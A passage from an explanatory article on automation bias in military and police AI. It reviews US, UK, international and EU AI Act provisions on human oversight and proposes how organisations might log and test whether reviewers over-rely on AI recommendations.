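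For that review, published on 14 October 2026, the GAO surveyed officials about ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Most had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets, but four said their project's requirements were not aligned with them. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system once it was in use, and without monitoring nobody would notice if staff began to rely on it too much. The sample was small, though, and some projects were at an early stage.

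The Pentagon's AI oversight office had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). The article also reports that 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's responsible-AI plan were incomplete in April, and that the council coordinating the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. The Pentagon accepted the GAO's recommendations to staff the office and give the council a charter, but its officials had said they were unlikely to fill the vacancies.

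A January 2026 memo committed the department to becoming an "AI-first" fighting force, and ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* describes the 2026 AI strategy as one that prioritises speed. Speed can conflict with sound reliance because each new model needs fresh testing and staff need time to learn where it fails.

Britain's JSP 936, a Ministry of Defence directive from November 2024, turns principles the ministry adopted in 2022 into duties for people who develop and use military AI. One principle is that the relevant people must "appropriately" understand a system and its outputs. A team could take "appropriately" to require only a briefing, or to require testing whether operators can predict which cases the system will get wrong.

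### What the international texts ask for

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, says states should train the people who use or approve the use of military AI "to mitigate the risk of automation bias". The declaration is not legally binding, and a state could follow this recommendation by running a course that does not change anyone's behaviour.

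Diplomats in Geneva have been discussing autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. A draft from December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), says states should take measures "to prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". It also calls for realistic simulations, training and understandable interfaces. The draft covers only weapons that identify, select and engage targets without a human operator intervening. It would therefore exclude systems whose recommendations a person approves, where over-reliance is most obviously a problem.

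Governments disagree about how much such wording should bind them. In March 2026 the United States rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care", according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*. During the final negotiations, Türkiye said that references to control and human judgement created no new legal standards, according to a machine-generated United Nations transcript. The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September.

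The convention's review conference in November 2026 then gave experts two years to develop an instrument and to recommend whether it should be binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief called this a "significant achievement", while the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The wording on automation bias is currently not binding.

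### The EU's AI Act and the police

The EU's AI Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, but it covers many police systems. Its high-risk list includes software that assesses a person's risk of becoming a crime victim, as VioGén does, provided the software counts as AI. Article 14 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can question and override the output, and can "remain aware" of their possible tendency to over-rely on it.

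Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that this duty is hard to enforce and falls mainly on the companies that provide the systems. A company can put a warning on the screen, but it can't control the workload, deadlines and penalties at a police station, which may matter more. Awareness may also be the wrong goal, since the students who missed the spacecraft's faults had all been warned.

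The Act's most concrete requirement concerns remote biometric identification, which includes many face searches. Police may not act on an identification unless at least two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. But EU or national law can waive this requirement for police as disproportionate. The Act doesn't require the second person to be unaware of the first one's answer, and both could make the same comparison of faces. A separate provision forbids police to make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based solely on a search of recorded images.

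Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in a decision that significantly affects them, and of the decision's main elements. But other laws can restrict this right, and police often have grounds for secrecy during an investigation.

Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed the EU AI Act's oversight duties for listed high-risk uses, such as policing, until 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

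| Rule | What it asks of people | Does it cover software that only recommends? | What could an inspector measure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Appropriate judgement over the use of force | Largely not | How the weapon performs in tests |
| Pentagon tenets | Oversight, testing and monitoring | Yes | Whether monitoring takes place |
| JSP 936 | Appropriate understanding | Yes | Whatever the project team decides to test |
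| Political Declaration | Training against automation bias | Yes | Whether training took place |
| Geneva draft | Measures against automation bias | No | Whether measures exist |
| AI Act | Awareness, and two people for some face searches | Yes, for listed police uses | How many people checked |

None of these provisions limits how often people may follow wrong advice. A rule that did might require reviewers, in regular tests, to reject at least 80% of wrong recommendations and accept at least 90% of correct ones. It would need both thresholds, because a reviewer could meet the first by rejecting everything.

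### What an organisation should log

To enforce such a rule, or just to learn how its staff use a system, an organisation would need to record:

- the recommendation, its confidence score and the version of the model
- the reviewer's own judgement before seeing the recommendation, at least in a random sample of cases
- which evidence the reviewer opened, and for how long
- the final decision and the reason for it, whether or not it matched the recommendation
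- what turned out to be true, and how anyone found out.

The AI Act requires logs of remote biometric identification to record when police used the system, which database they searched, the images that led to a match and who verified the result. An inspector could see from these logs that two officers approved a match, but not whether either had doubted it beforehand or whether the match was right.

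Asking reviewers for a first judgement in only one case out of ten would keep most of the time the software saves and still provide the data needed to calculate the measures of Schemmer and colleagues. Reviewers shouldn't know in advance which cases will be sampled, or they may take more care over those than over the rest.

Ordinary cases contain too few errors to measure over-reliance quickly. If 2% of recommendations are wrong, a thorough reassessment of 200 cases will find about four errors. The organisation can speed up the measurement by planting cases with known answers. If its reviewers catch 24 of 30 planted errors, their true detection rate is probably between 61% and 92%. If they catch 96 of 120, the range narrows to about 72% to 87%. Over several months, a unit can review enough planted cases to be judged this way, but a single officer seldom can.

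Someone outside the team has to intercept every planted test case before it leads to an arrest or a strike, and staff should know that such tests take place. The planted cases must also resemble the system's real mistakes, because a reviewer who can spot a crude fake may still approve a strike on a school that the database wrongly lists as a naval facility.
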